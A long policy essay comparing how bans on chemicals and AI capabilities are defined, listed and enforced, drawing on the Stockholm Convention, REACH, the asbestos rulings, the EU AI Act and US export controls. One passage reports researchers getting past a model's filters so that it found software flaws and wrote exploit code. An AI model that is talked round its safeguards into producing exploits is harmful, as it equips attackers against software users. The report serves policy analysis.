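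One reader of *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* objected that most serious proposals already define what is banned by inputs, such as owning more than eight of the best AI chips. The lawyer accepted that the original claim was too broad and said it was mainly about the language of public campaigns.

Another reader thought campaign language did not need to be precise. The American "assault weapons" ban had a vague name, but the law listed particular models, features and magazines holding more than ten rounds. The lawyer agreed, but said campaigners still need an answer when a legislator asks what to put in the bill. A third reader thought the law was precise about the wrong things, since many of the listed features were largely cosmetic and more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

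Others preferred to start with a definition that is too broad and narrow it as knowledge improves, because a perfect one could take too long. One suggested treating every system as AGI unless its developer can show that it cannot be dangerous. A critic replied that, by the same logic, a glass of tap water would be a nuclear weapon until someone proved otherwise. That is a fair objection to the wording, but regulators require proof that new medicines are safe before allowing them, without presuming that every new medicine is poisonous.

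A reader in Tokyo replied that Japan's tax authority deliberately keeps some rules vague and punishes companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith. It publishes answers to companies' questions but is not bound by them. Vague rules can therefore discourage companies from getting as close as possible to what is forbidden, provided that the authority is competent and hard to corrupt. The lawyer doubted that this would work in Europe and worried that companies would move dangerous projects abroad, though precise bans carry that risk too.

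### What AI researchers think of red lines

The same disagreement appears among people who build AI. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, March 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers about AI that can do AI research. Such systems might design better successors, which would design still better ones. Twenty of the researchers named this as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

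The team invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers asked whether any red lines should trigger a big response from developers or governments. They also had an optional question about a possible treaty stating that AI systems should not copy or improve themselves autonomously.

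The researchers were split on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw three problems:

- **Specification.** A precise threshold, such as a score on a particular test, drifts away from the danger it is meant to capture. A vague one, such as "autonomous self-improvement", is hard to measure.
- **Verification and enforcement.** One company researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they were following the rules. Some thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance.
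- **Timing and competition.** A line drawn too early could block useful work, and one drawn too late would achieve nothing.

One former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Five participants clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, for example through mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its research. Such reports would help because half of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view expected companies to use these systems only internally, where customers and journalists would never see them.

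These results are useful for understanding people's reasons, but they provide little evidence of how common each opinion is. Only 14% of those invited took part, ten participants came through personal contacts and referrals, and one author did the main coding of the transcripts alone. The study also defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response, which is milder than a ban, so someone could support a red line and still oppose a ban.

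Anthropic repeatedly changed its own threshold for automated research in 2026, which suggests that the specification problem was real. The company was free to choose wording that suited its own models, but it still could not settle on a definition.

### Why proxies drift

Legislators often regulate a measurable proxy because they cannot measure the danger itself. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from LawAI, a legal research institute, examines what happens when the proxy fails. A speed limit is a decent proxy for safe driving, even though some people drive safely above it and others dangerously below it. Proxies are less reliable for new technology because the connection between the measurement and the danger can change after the law passes.

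A 1967 treaty, for instance, banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed missiles that followed an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so the ban technically did not cover them. A 1992 American law on home recording failed more completely. Congress expected people to copy music on digital tape, and excluded recordings stored on computer hard drives. When MP3 players arrived, they copied music from hard drives. A court held that the law did not cover them, while accepting that this reading would "effectively eviscerate" it.

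A ban on a proxy can also cover more than lawmakers intended. In 1998 Congress banned tools for breaking the encryption on films and music. It had physical "black boxes" in mind, but pirates used software, so courts applied the ban to computer code and web links. This created a free-speech problem that nobody had planned for.

Training compute has the same weaknesses. Aguirre accepts that it is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability as developers find more efficient training methods. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only a tenth as many in about two years at the low estimate, or in less than seven months at the high one. The high estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress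 Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which reached it by weighting some capability levels more than others. The median from the same data is a factor of 16, which would mean about ten months.

Developers can also add capability without a large training run. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that frontier models now gain capability mainly from extra computing used while they answer, which a training threshold does not count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that a developer can train a small model on a large one's outputs, or retrain an existing model on specialist material, typically with less than 1% of the original computing.

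Meanwhile, the threshold covers more and more ordinary models as companies spend more on training, so a single number can include ordinary models and still miss dangerous ones. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, which dates from 2023. Experts and governments had asked for an update, but the European Commission had not committed to one.

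Some dangerous systems are too small for any plausible compute limit to cover. Gupta and Reddie describe targeting models used by Ukraine's military that are about a thousandth of the size of the smallest language models. This is a strong argument against using compute to define AI weapons in general, but a weaker one against using it to define broad abilities that appear first in the largest models.

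Rules based on a proxy can also change for political reasons unrelated to the danger they were meant to limit. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework that used computing power and chip performance to control the spread of advanced AI. Within four months, under a new president, it announced that it would withdraw the framework, citing burdens on industry and harm to diplomacy. In December 2025 the government approved exports of powerful chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie argue that officials had never defined the misuse they wanted to prevent, so the debate was about chips and trade, and nobody had to show that the danger had changed.

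*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes that statistics on how people use a model may track risk well but are hard to collect, while training compute is easy to measure but may be a poor guide. It suggests combining compute with test results. LawAI recommends relying less on proxies, reviewing them often and stating a rule's purpose in its text. EU laws already do this in their preambles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that these preambles are not binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the law.

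A compute threshold is safest as a trigger for inspection, like the chemical schedules. If it only determines who must report, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to file some paperwork, and a dangerous model below it can still fall under the ban. Barnett's regime cannot use the threshold that way because its purpose is to stop dangerous models from ever existing, so the threshold has to define what is banned. Governments would then have to keep lowering it as methods improve. Barnett accepts that a pause of more than a few months would probably also require restrictions on AI research.

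## How a chemical or an AI practice gets onto a prohibited list

Once lawmakers have defined what a ban covers, someone has to decide whether a particular chemical or AI practice meets the definition. Listing procedures differ mainly in who has to supply the evidence and how much is required. Asbestos was already known to cause cancer when the United States tried to ban it in 1989, but the ban failed because the law also required proof that a milder restriction would not be enough.

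### The Stockholm Convention procedure

Any member of the Stockholm Convention can propose adding a substance to its lists of persistent organic pollutants. A committee of 31 experts nominated by governments reviews the proposal in three stages, described in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025). A conference of all the members then decides whether to list the substance.

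The committee first screens the substance against four criteria in Annex D of the treaty:

| Property | Numerical test | Other evidence that can count |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Half-life (the time half of it takes to break down) above two months in water, or six months in soil or sediment | Other evidence that it lasts long enough to be a concern |
| Bioaccumulation | Concentration in aquatic species more than 5,000 times that in the water or, without such data, a log Kow above 5 | High build-up in other species, high toxicity, or monitoring of wildlife |
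| Long-range transport | Half-life above two days in air, for substances that travel mainly that way | Measurements far from any source, or models of how it moves |
| Harm | None | Evidence of harm to people or the environment, or toxicity data that suggest it |

Log Kow measures how much better a substance dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol that stands in for body fat, than in water. A value of 5 means 100,000 times better. The treaty requires the committee to apply the criteria flexibly, so a substance can meet them through field measurements when laboratory figures are missing.

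In the second stage, the committee writes a risk profile to assess whether the substance's long-range transport is likely to cause significant harm that would justify global action. Under the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal at this stage. The third stage is a risk management evaluation, which covers costs, alternatives and effects on society. The committee then recommends whether to list the substance and in which annex.

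The conference meets every two years. Its members try to reach consensus, but if all efforts fail, three-quarters of those voting can adopt a listing. A new listing automatically binds most members one year after they receive formal notice, although some can opt out and others have chosen to be bound only if they opt in.

The insecticide chlorpyrifos took about four years to go from nomination to listing. The EU nominated it in 2021, and it passed screening in January 2022. That September the committee postponed the risk profile because some members questioned how severe the harm was. It adopted the profile in October 2023 and recommended listing in September 2024, and the conference listed chlorpyrifos in spring 2025, with exemptions. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, took far longer. The committee agreed to draft their risk profile in 2006 and did not recommend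 listing until 2016.

The conference has listed all 22 pollutants the committee has recommended, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Any difficulties with a nomination arise in the committee.

### How one candidate stalled in 2025

At its October 2025 meeting, the committee had only one candidate to review, a family of brominated dioxins and furans, and several members expected an easy decision. These chemicals are toxic by-products of burning waste and of making or recycling some plastics. Nobody produces them on purpose, and the measures countries already take against chlorinated dioxins and furans would mostly work on them too.

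But few people had studied the chemicals, because nobody had a commercial interest in them. Up to 4,200 variants are possible in theory, and most have no test data. The risk profile filled the gaps by inferring the toxicity of untested variants from that of similar chemicals. Members from China and India found this unconvincing and wanted better evidence that pollution carried to remote regions does harm there.

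Fifteen members supported adopting the profile and collecting more information afterwards. The Zambian member asked the objectors for evidence that the criteria were not met. The Chinese member answered that the "burden of proof" lay with those who wanted to proceed. The committee had once advanced another insecticide, endosulfan, by majority votes. The Chinese member opposed voting this time, and the chair deferred the decision for a year. A risk management evaluation would still have to follow, and the committee meets only once a year, so no new substance was on course to reach the next conference, in 2027.

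The treaty puts a fairly light burden on a substance's proposers, but the committee's habit of deciding by consensus makes it much heavier, because two or three members who want more certainty can hold up the rest. The committee asked for more information on the link between long-range transport and harm, and one member could recall only one earlier pollutant for which anyone had conclusively shown that link. Some participants feared that future candidates would have to meet the same standard, which most of the substances already on the list could not have met.

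### Whether the list is growing too fast

Other critics think the procedure is too easy. In *The Stockholm Convention at a Crossroads* (2024), the environmental chemists Frank Wania and Michael McLachlan argued that questionable nominations and poor compliance threaten the treaty. In their view, so many chemicals can now pass the screening stage that it no longer filters anything. If the list keeps growing, it may exceed what countries can carry out and "jeopardize the acceptance of the convention".

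Scheringer, Ashta and colleagues (2025), in *Correspondence on “The Stockholm Convention at a Crossroads”*, reply that screening is useful even if it rejects very few chemicals, because it provides a basis for the much longer risk profile. They add that governments also filter chemicals before nominating them, since a nomination takes a lot of work and governments have no reason to do it for an obscure chemical. If countries struggle to carry out their duties, they argue, other countries should help them rather than hold back nominations.

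The two sides also disagree about the conference's 2023 listing of UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight. Part of the case for listing was that UV-328 travels in floating plastic, which seabirds swallow. Wania and McLachlan objected that the same argument would cover any chemical found in floating debris. They also suggested that the birds might have picked up plastic from fishing gear used nearby, and that the risk profile should have used the median measurement instead of an unusually high one.

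Scheringer and colleagues are more convincing about transport than about the high measurement. An additive that breaks down quickly would fail the persistence test however far its plastic drifted, and they argue that UV-328 meets all four criteria even if plastic is ignored. They also cite a later study that found UV-328 on remote islands in plastic pellets of a kind that comes from coastal industry, not from boats. On the measurement, they are right that a high reading can be valid, because some birds swallow far more plastic than others. But the committee also has to judge whether the harm is significant, which depends partly on how many birds are affected.

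Wania and McLachlan ask whether responsibility for compliance could move from states to the companies that release the chemicals. Scheringer and colleagues answer that a treaty can bind only states, and that amending this one to involve industry more would be slow and difficult. They do not explain where poorer countries would find the inspectors and laboratories for a longer list. The treaty's members agreed on a procedure for handling non-compliance only in 2023, 19 years after the treaty took effect. Still, leaving a harmful substance off the list because countries enforce older bans badly would not protect anyone from it.

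### REACH splits the burden in two

The EU's REACH law has separate routes to authorisation and restriction, and they put the burden of proof on different parties.

Authorisation starts with the candidate list. A member state or the European Chemicals Agency proposes a substance for its intrinsic properties, such as causing cancer, or being toxic, persistent and prone to build up in living tissue. After a public consultation, a committee of member states can add the substance to the list by unanimous agreement. If they disagree, the Commission decides. At this stage the authorities need to prove only that the substance is hazardous, not that it is harming anyone.

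The candidate list has around 250 entries. Listing does not ban a substance, but suppliers must tell business customers, and any consumer who asks, when a product contains more than 0.1% of it by weight. The agency then recommends some of the candidates for the authorisation list, which has about 60 entries, and the Commission sets their sunset dates. From then on, any company that wants to keep using the substance has to make the case for permission, and should be refused if its evidence on risks, benefits and alternatives is poor.

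With a restriction, the authorities carry the burden of proof throughout. They have to show an unacceptable risk that needs EU-wide action. One expert committee assesses the risk and another assesses the costs and benefits. The Commission then drafts a measure for member states to vote on.

Restriction is slower than authorisation but covers more. Authorisation does not apply to substances inside imported goods, so foreign manufacturers could keep selling products that contained 2,4-dinitrotoluene in the EU after its sunset date passed in 2015. The EU closed that gap only when it adopted a restriction in April 2026.

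An AI law could divide the burden of proof as chemical authorisation does, requiring the regulator to prove that a dangerous capability exists and the developer to prove that its safeguards work. The regulator's task would be harder than it is for carcinogens because current capability tests are weak.

### Adding nerve agents to the chemical weapons schedules

In 2019 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention changed its schedules for the first time. The unlisted nerve agent used in Salisbury in March 2018 belonged to a group, often called Novichoks, that Soviet scientists had developed. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of these agents to Schedule 1.

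The treaty has a simplified procedure for technical changes to its annexes. If the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends a change, the change is approved unless a treaty member objects within 90 days. The Council recommended the proposal in January 2019. Russia, which had put forward a list of its own, objected, so the matter went to the full conference. After negotiations over the Russian list, the conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020.

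Adoption came 13 months after the proposal, even though Britain had blamed Russia for the attack. The proposers had to show only that the chemicals fitted the guidelines for Schedule 1, which cover past use as a weapon and close similarity to listed agents. They did not have to argue that these agents should be illegal, because the treaty already banned using any toxic chemical as a weapon. Nobody had to weigh costs to industry either, because Novichoks have practically no peaceful use.

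The same would be true of AI under a general ban on using it to develop weapons. Adding a new kind of model to an inspection list would then be a technical decision that experts could make quickly. But a detailed list can also help people who want to build weapons. Governments had long avoided discussing the structures of Novichoks in public, and a list of which AI capabilities bring someone closest to a biological weapon would raise the same concern.

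### The American asbestos ban

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began work on an asbestos ban in 1979 and issued it in July 1989. The rule would have ended the manufacture, import and sale of almost all asbestos products in three stages by 1997. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 a federal appeals court struck down most of it in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

The court accepted that asbestos is dangerous. But the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, and to support its choice with substantial evidence. The court said the agency should have started with the mildest option, such as warning labels, and worked upwards until it found one that reduced the risk to a reasonable level. A ban was the harshest measure available and so needed the most justification, but the EPA had compared it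 mainly with doing nothing.

The judges also looked at the products one at a time. The EPA estimated that the whole ban would save 148 to 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, and cost $450 million to $800 million. That is roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. But the ban on asbestos pipe alone would save three lives over 13 years and cost $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million per life. The court also criticised the agency for not properly assessing the dangers of substitutes, including the possibility that cars with asbestos-free brakes would crash more often.

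Much of the court's reasoning is sound, and the comparison rule also compares a ban with the best alternative and counts the harm from substitutes. However, the court required the EPA to work out the effects of every milder option, and the product stayed on sale when those figures were missing. The agency did not use this power to ban another existing chemical before Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

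Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement. The EPA now first decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and may not consider costs at this stage. If it finds such a risk, it must regulate the chemical until the risk is no longer unreasonable, and it considers costs only in choosing how. The law also sets deadlines. Asbestos was one of the first ten chemicals the agency evaluated under the new rules, and in March 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type that American companies were still importing.

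Industry groups, a trade union and asbestos campaigners challenged the new ban, and the case went to the same appeals court. In June 2025 the EPA told the court it would reconsider the rule. It dropped that plan a month later and left the ban in force, with the lawsuits unresolved.

The evidence that asbestos causes cancer was overwhelming in 1989. The 2024 ban was easier to justify partly because few American companies still used asbestos, but the change in the law helped at least as much. A legislature that wants regulators to be able to ban AI capabilities should therefore be careful with phrases like "least burdensome". Under such a standard, the regulator of a new technology would have to predict the effects of safeguards that nobody has tried.

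### Two procedures in the EU's AI Act

The EU made the AI Act's high-risk list easier to extend than its bans. The Commission can add a use to the high-risk list through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council (which represents the member states' governments) objects, normally within three months. The new use must fall within one of eight areas already in the law, such as employment or policing, and must be at least as risky as the uses already listed. The Commission must consider factors such as how many people the system affects, whether they can opt out and how easily someone can correct a bad result.

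To add a ban, Parliament and the Council have to pass a new law. The Commission reviews the list of banned practices every year but can only propose changes to it, whereas it can add to the high-risk list itself. This division is reasonable because wrongly listing a product as high-risk gives its maker extra paperwork, while wrongly banning it removes it from the market. But the EU can ban a new danger quickly only if Parliament and the Council are willing to act quickly.

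The Act puts more of the burden on companies for the largest general-purpose models. A provider whose model passes the threshold of 10^25 operations must notify the Commission within two weeks. If the provider thinks the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, it must argue this itself, and the Commission can reject the argument. This resembles REACH authorisation, except that the Act presumes danger from the amount of computing power used, while under REACH the authorities must prove it.

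### The EU ban on sexual imagery

EU law used to deal with sexual deepfakes only indirectly, through rules on privacy and transparency. Michael McNamara, who co-led the European Parliament's work on the new ban, told Euronews (2026) that people saw "a lacuna in the law".

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a bill to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the original text did not include the ban on nudification. Then people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make large numbers of sexualised images of real people. In mid-January 2026 members of the European Parliament called for a ban under the AI Act, and a Commission spokesperson said only that it was "looking into the matter", according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*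 (2026).

In March the Council added a ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material to its negotiating position. Parliament added one on intimate images made without consent. The two reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). Parliament approved the final text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication. The ban started applying on 2 December, as reported in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

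The EU went from the first calls for a ban to a finished law in about six months, compared with four years for chlorpyrifos. Public anger helped, but it was also lucky that a suitable bill with a deadline was already before Parliament. ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026) notes that the law appeared nine days before the high-risk rules it postponed were due to apply. If the scandal had come a year later, supporters would probably have had to persuade the Commission to propose a new bill.

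The wording is narrower than "a ban on nudification apps" suggests. It covers selling, supplying or using an AI system that generates or alters realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A second clause covers child sexual abuse material. Providers of systems with another purpose can comply by adding adequate safeguards, and users break the law only if they intend to make the material.

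The preamble to the European Union regulation further limits what is banned. The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or changes to the background of an existing picture. Doctors can use AI images of an unconscious patient in an emergency. Where national law gives them a defence, police and safety testers can generate child sexual abuse material for investigations or to test a system's safeguards.

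Lawmakers did not have to meet a numerical test or write a risk profile. In the preamble, they state that intimate material made without consent "constitutes sexual violence and abuse" and argue that the ban is a proportionate limit on free expression and on business. That reasoning is enough for a ban based on rights, because a single case shows the wrong, but it would be much less satisfactory for a ban on a capability such as virus design, where people disagree about whether the danger is real.

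The burden of proof shifts again when an authority enforces the ban. The purpose of an app that advertises undressing people should be easy to show. For a general image generator, the authority has to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Under the preamble, their adequacy depends on the state of the art and on how the provider released the system, for example as open source. The test is stricter for apps that make intimate images of consenting adults, because providers are expected to distribute them in a way that allows the depicted person's consent to be collected and demonstrated. Missing records will therefore count against the provider. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, puts the maximum fine at the higher of €35 million and 7% of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies.

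### The American export controls of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models off the market for more than two weeks without any listing procedure. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary scheme to vet advanced models for up to a month before release, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

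Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong filters and gave Mythos 5, with fewer filters, to a small group of trusted organisations. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

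Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, in which it tells a company privately that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that officials often send such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese customers, and that public rules often follow. This letter was unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

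The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter. One is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other concerns items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never used either to support a worldwide licence requirement of this kind. It had also published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access.

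The government was concerned by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow bypass were enough to recall it. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had brought the controls on itself through "recklessness" in its response to the problem (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

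Anthropic's later tests support its side of the argument. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some from other companies, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong incentive to play down the problem. But the government published no evidence that Fable 5 had given attackers anything new, and it did not impose similar controls on the other models.

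Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June it let certain trusted partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff. On 30 June it withdrew all the 12 June controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and faster warnings about ways around its filters.

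No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn it but dropped the case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The government could therefore issue a similar order. It may not need to, because companies now have a strong incentive to agree in advance. In the same month, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, according to DW.

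The letter reversed the usual burden of proof. Commerce could act without publicly demonstrating a danger, while Anthropic had to convince officials that its model was safe without a written account of their concerns. The main argument for this approach was speed. Listing a chemical under the Stockholm Convention takes years, and a dangerous model can do a lot of damage in that time and would be obsolete by the end of it.

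Governments can act quickly and still follow a procedure. Under REACH, a member state that sees an urgent danger can restrict a chemical at once, but must immediately give its reasons to the Commission and the other members. The Commission then has 60 days to approve the measure for a fixed period or order the state to withdraw it. If the Commission approves a restriction, the state has three months to submit a full case for an EU-wide one. An AI law could copy this procedure almost unchanged, with shorter deadlines and a confidential annex for details that would help attackers. Mayer Brown suggests a more modest step under existing American law. The Commerce Department would publish the technical features that concern it in a temporary category of the export control list, so that every developer would know the limit.

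## How industry substitutes, and how to write a ban that expects it

When a product is banned, its users still need something that does the same job. A factory that made hard, clear plastic with a banned ingredient will look for a replacement that works in its existing machines. The best candidate is usually the chemical closest to the banned one in structure. But the features that make a molecule useful are often the ones that make it harmful. For instance, the carbon–fluorine bonds that make coatings grease-proof also stop the chemicals from breaking down in a river.

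*Grouping strategies for assessing and managing persistent and mobile substances* (Chirsir, Palm and colleagues, 2024) calls replacing a banned chemical with a close relative "drop-in substitution". If the replacement is similarly harmful or worse, it is a regrettable substitution. Regulators usually handle chemicals one at a time, which encourages such substitutions. By the time they ban a chemical, scientists have studied it for decades but may have hardly studied its relatives. Regulators tend to assume that a chemical with too little data poses no risk, as *Advancing the science on chemical classes* (Maffini, Rayasam and colleagues, 2023) points out.

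In the comparison rule, substitution raises the residual share under a ban. If a fraction s of the old use moves to a substitute that does k times as much harm, a share s × k of the original harm remains, in addition to any harm from illegal use. In the earlier example, the ban with few substitutes would lose its advantage entirely if another fifth of users switched to something a quarter as harmful.

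### Bisphenols in "BPA-free" products

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastics, can linings and till receipts. It imitates the hormone oestrogen, and from the late 2000s several governments banned it from baby bottles. Companies began selling "BPA-free" products, many of which contained bisphenol S (BPS) or bisphenol F (BPF) instead.

*Bisphenol S and F* (Rochester and Bolden, 2015) reviews 32 studies of the two substitutes. The table gives the substitutes' average potency in laboratory tests that also measured BPA, and the levels an earlier study found in the urine of 100 American adults.

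| | BPA | BPS | BPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oestrogen-like potency, with BPA as 1 | 1 | 0.32 (range 0.01–0.90) | 1.07 (range 0.10–4.83) |
| Share of adults with it in their urine | 95% | 78% | 55% |
| Highest level, in nanograms per millilitre | 37.7 | 12.3 | 212 |

On these figures, switching to BPF did not reduce the harm, while switching to BPS may have. Even that is uncertain, because BPS was about as potent as natural oestrogen in tests of a different hormone pathway. Only seven of the 32 studies used live animals, and hormonal activity in a laboratory dish does not show how much disease a chemical causes. But nobody had established that the substitutes were safer before millions of people were exposed to them. *Regrettable Substitutes and the Brain* (Morales-Grahl, Hilz and Gore, 2024) reports that scientists now detect BPA in people less often and BPS and BPF more often.

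### From PFOA to GenX

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that repel water and grease and last so long that people call them "forever chemicals". Two of the best known, PFOS and PFOA, have chains of eight carbon atoms. The EU banned most uses of PFOS from 2006. The Stockholm Convention listed PFOS in 2009, PFOA in 2019 and a third PFAS, PFHxS, in 2022.

Manufacturers began replacing PFOA before the treaty restricted it. In 2006 the main American manufacturers agreed to stop using PFOA by 2015, and in 2009 DuPont introduced a shorter, related compound called GenX. Other companies turned to similar compounds named ADONA and F-53B. *Four Chemical Trends Will Shape the Next Decade's Directions* (Kotthoff and Bücking, 2018) reports that levels of PFOS and PFOA in people were falling, but that researchers had found ADONA in the blood of German donors. It also cites a study that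 measured all the organic fluorine in stored German and Chinese blood samples. The part that chemists could not match to any known PFAS rose after 2000, so people were probably absorbing replacements that nobody was testing for.

GenX, a substitute for PFOA, leaves the body faster but travels more easily in water, so it may be better for people's blood but worse for their water supply. In 2013 researchers measured an average of 631 nanograms of GenX per litre in river water entering a treatment plant downstream of the GenX factory in North Carolina. That is about 60 times the drinking water limit that the EPA set in 2024 and later said it would withdraw. When scientists tested the blood of 344 people in the area in 2017 and 2018, after the factory had cut its discharges, they did not detect GenX.

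### Chlorinated paraffins

Chlorinated paraffins cool and lubricate metal-cutting tools and make PVC softer and less flammable. The short-chain kind has 10 to 13 carbon atoms and the medium-chain kind has 14 to 17. When the EU restricted the short-chain kind in metalworking in 2004, many companies bought the medium-chain kind instead.

A 2018 review by Juliane Glüge and colleagues found that levels of medium-chain chlorinated paraffins were rising in soil, wildlife and most sampled sediment cores, and were often higher than those of short-chain ones. The Stockholm Convention listed short chains in 2017 and medium chains in 2025. Its expert committee had to take each through all three stages of review, so medium chains stayed legal under the treaty for eight more years, although they had the same uses and raised the same concerns.

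### Refrigerants

The replacement of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) went much better. Companies first moved to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do far less damage to the ozone layer, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none. The Montreal Protocol's own figures for three common refrigerants show the improvement:

| Refrigerant | Ozone damage per tonne, with CFC-11 as 1 | Warming per tonne over 100 years, with carbon dioxide as 1 |
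|---|---|---|
| CFC-12 | 1 | 10,900 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 1,810 |
| HFC-134a | 0 | 1,430 |

Each step also cut the warming per tonne. But HFCs are still powerful greenhouse gases, and their use grew quickly as more people bought air conditioners, so governments agreed in 2016 to phase them down too.

HFCs were not a regrettable substitution, because waiting for a perfect refrigerant would have meant years of further damage to the ozone layer. An imperfect substitute can be worth accepting if regulators can restrict it later.

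Carmakers have since moved to a newer refrigerant, HFC-1234yf, which causes very little warming. But in the air it turns into trifluoroacetic acid, a tiny PFAS that hardly breaks down. Kotthoff and Bücking named this refrigerant and HFC-134a as suspected sources of the acid that researchers were finding in water around the world. Scientists still disagree about how harmful the acid is at present levels.

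### Banning the whole family

The obvious remedy is class listing, which bans a family of chemicals at once. Governments have done this for decades with polychlorinated biphenyls, a group of 209 related compounds once common in electrical equipment. Regulators can then apply what they know about the well-studied members of the family to the rest, a method called read-across.

Maffini and colleagues favour class listing but acknowledge its difficulties. A regulator can group chemicals by structure, by the organ they damage, by how they cause harm or by what people use them for, and each method produces a different list. A family that looks uniform may include members with very different hazards. Read-across also relies on the assumption that untested chemicals are no more toxic than the tested ones, which may not be true.

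A narrow class avoids some of these problems. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned eight phthalates, which soften plastic, from toys and other children's products because of their shared effect on male hormones. That left companies free to use anything outside the eight, and Morales-Grahl and colleagues found little research on how the replacements affect hormones or the developing brain.

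The EU is attempting a far broader restriction on PFAS. In January 2023, Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway proposed a restriction on the manufacture, sale and use of all PFAS except those that can fully degrade. A separate restriction covers firefighting foams. AIHA (2026), an association of workplace health specialists, puts the total at more than 10,000 substances, including some that nobody has made yet. A company therefore could not escape the ban by inventing a new PFAS.

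Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction* counts almost five and a half years of formal evaluation for the proposal. De la Flor Tejero's *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* (2026), a presentation from the European Chemicals Agency, records more than 5,600 comments from a six-month consultation in 2023. The five countries had examined 14 sectors in detail and had to add eight more. The agency's risk committee adopted its opinion in March 2026, and its economic committee adopted its own on 19 November. The restriction is still not law, although Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that the EU plans to legislate in early 2027.

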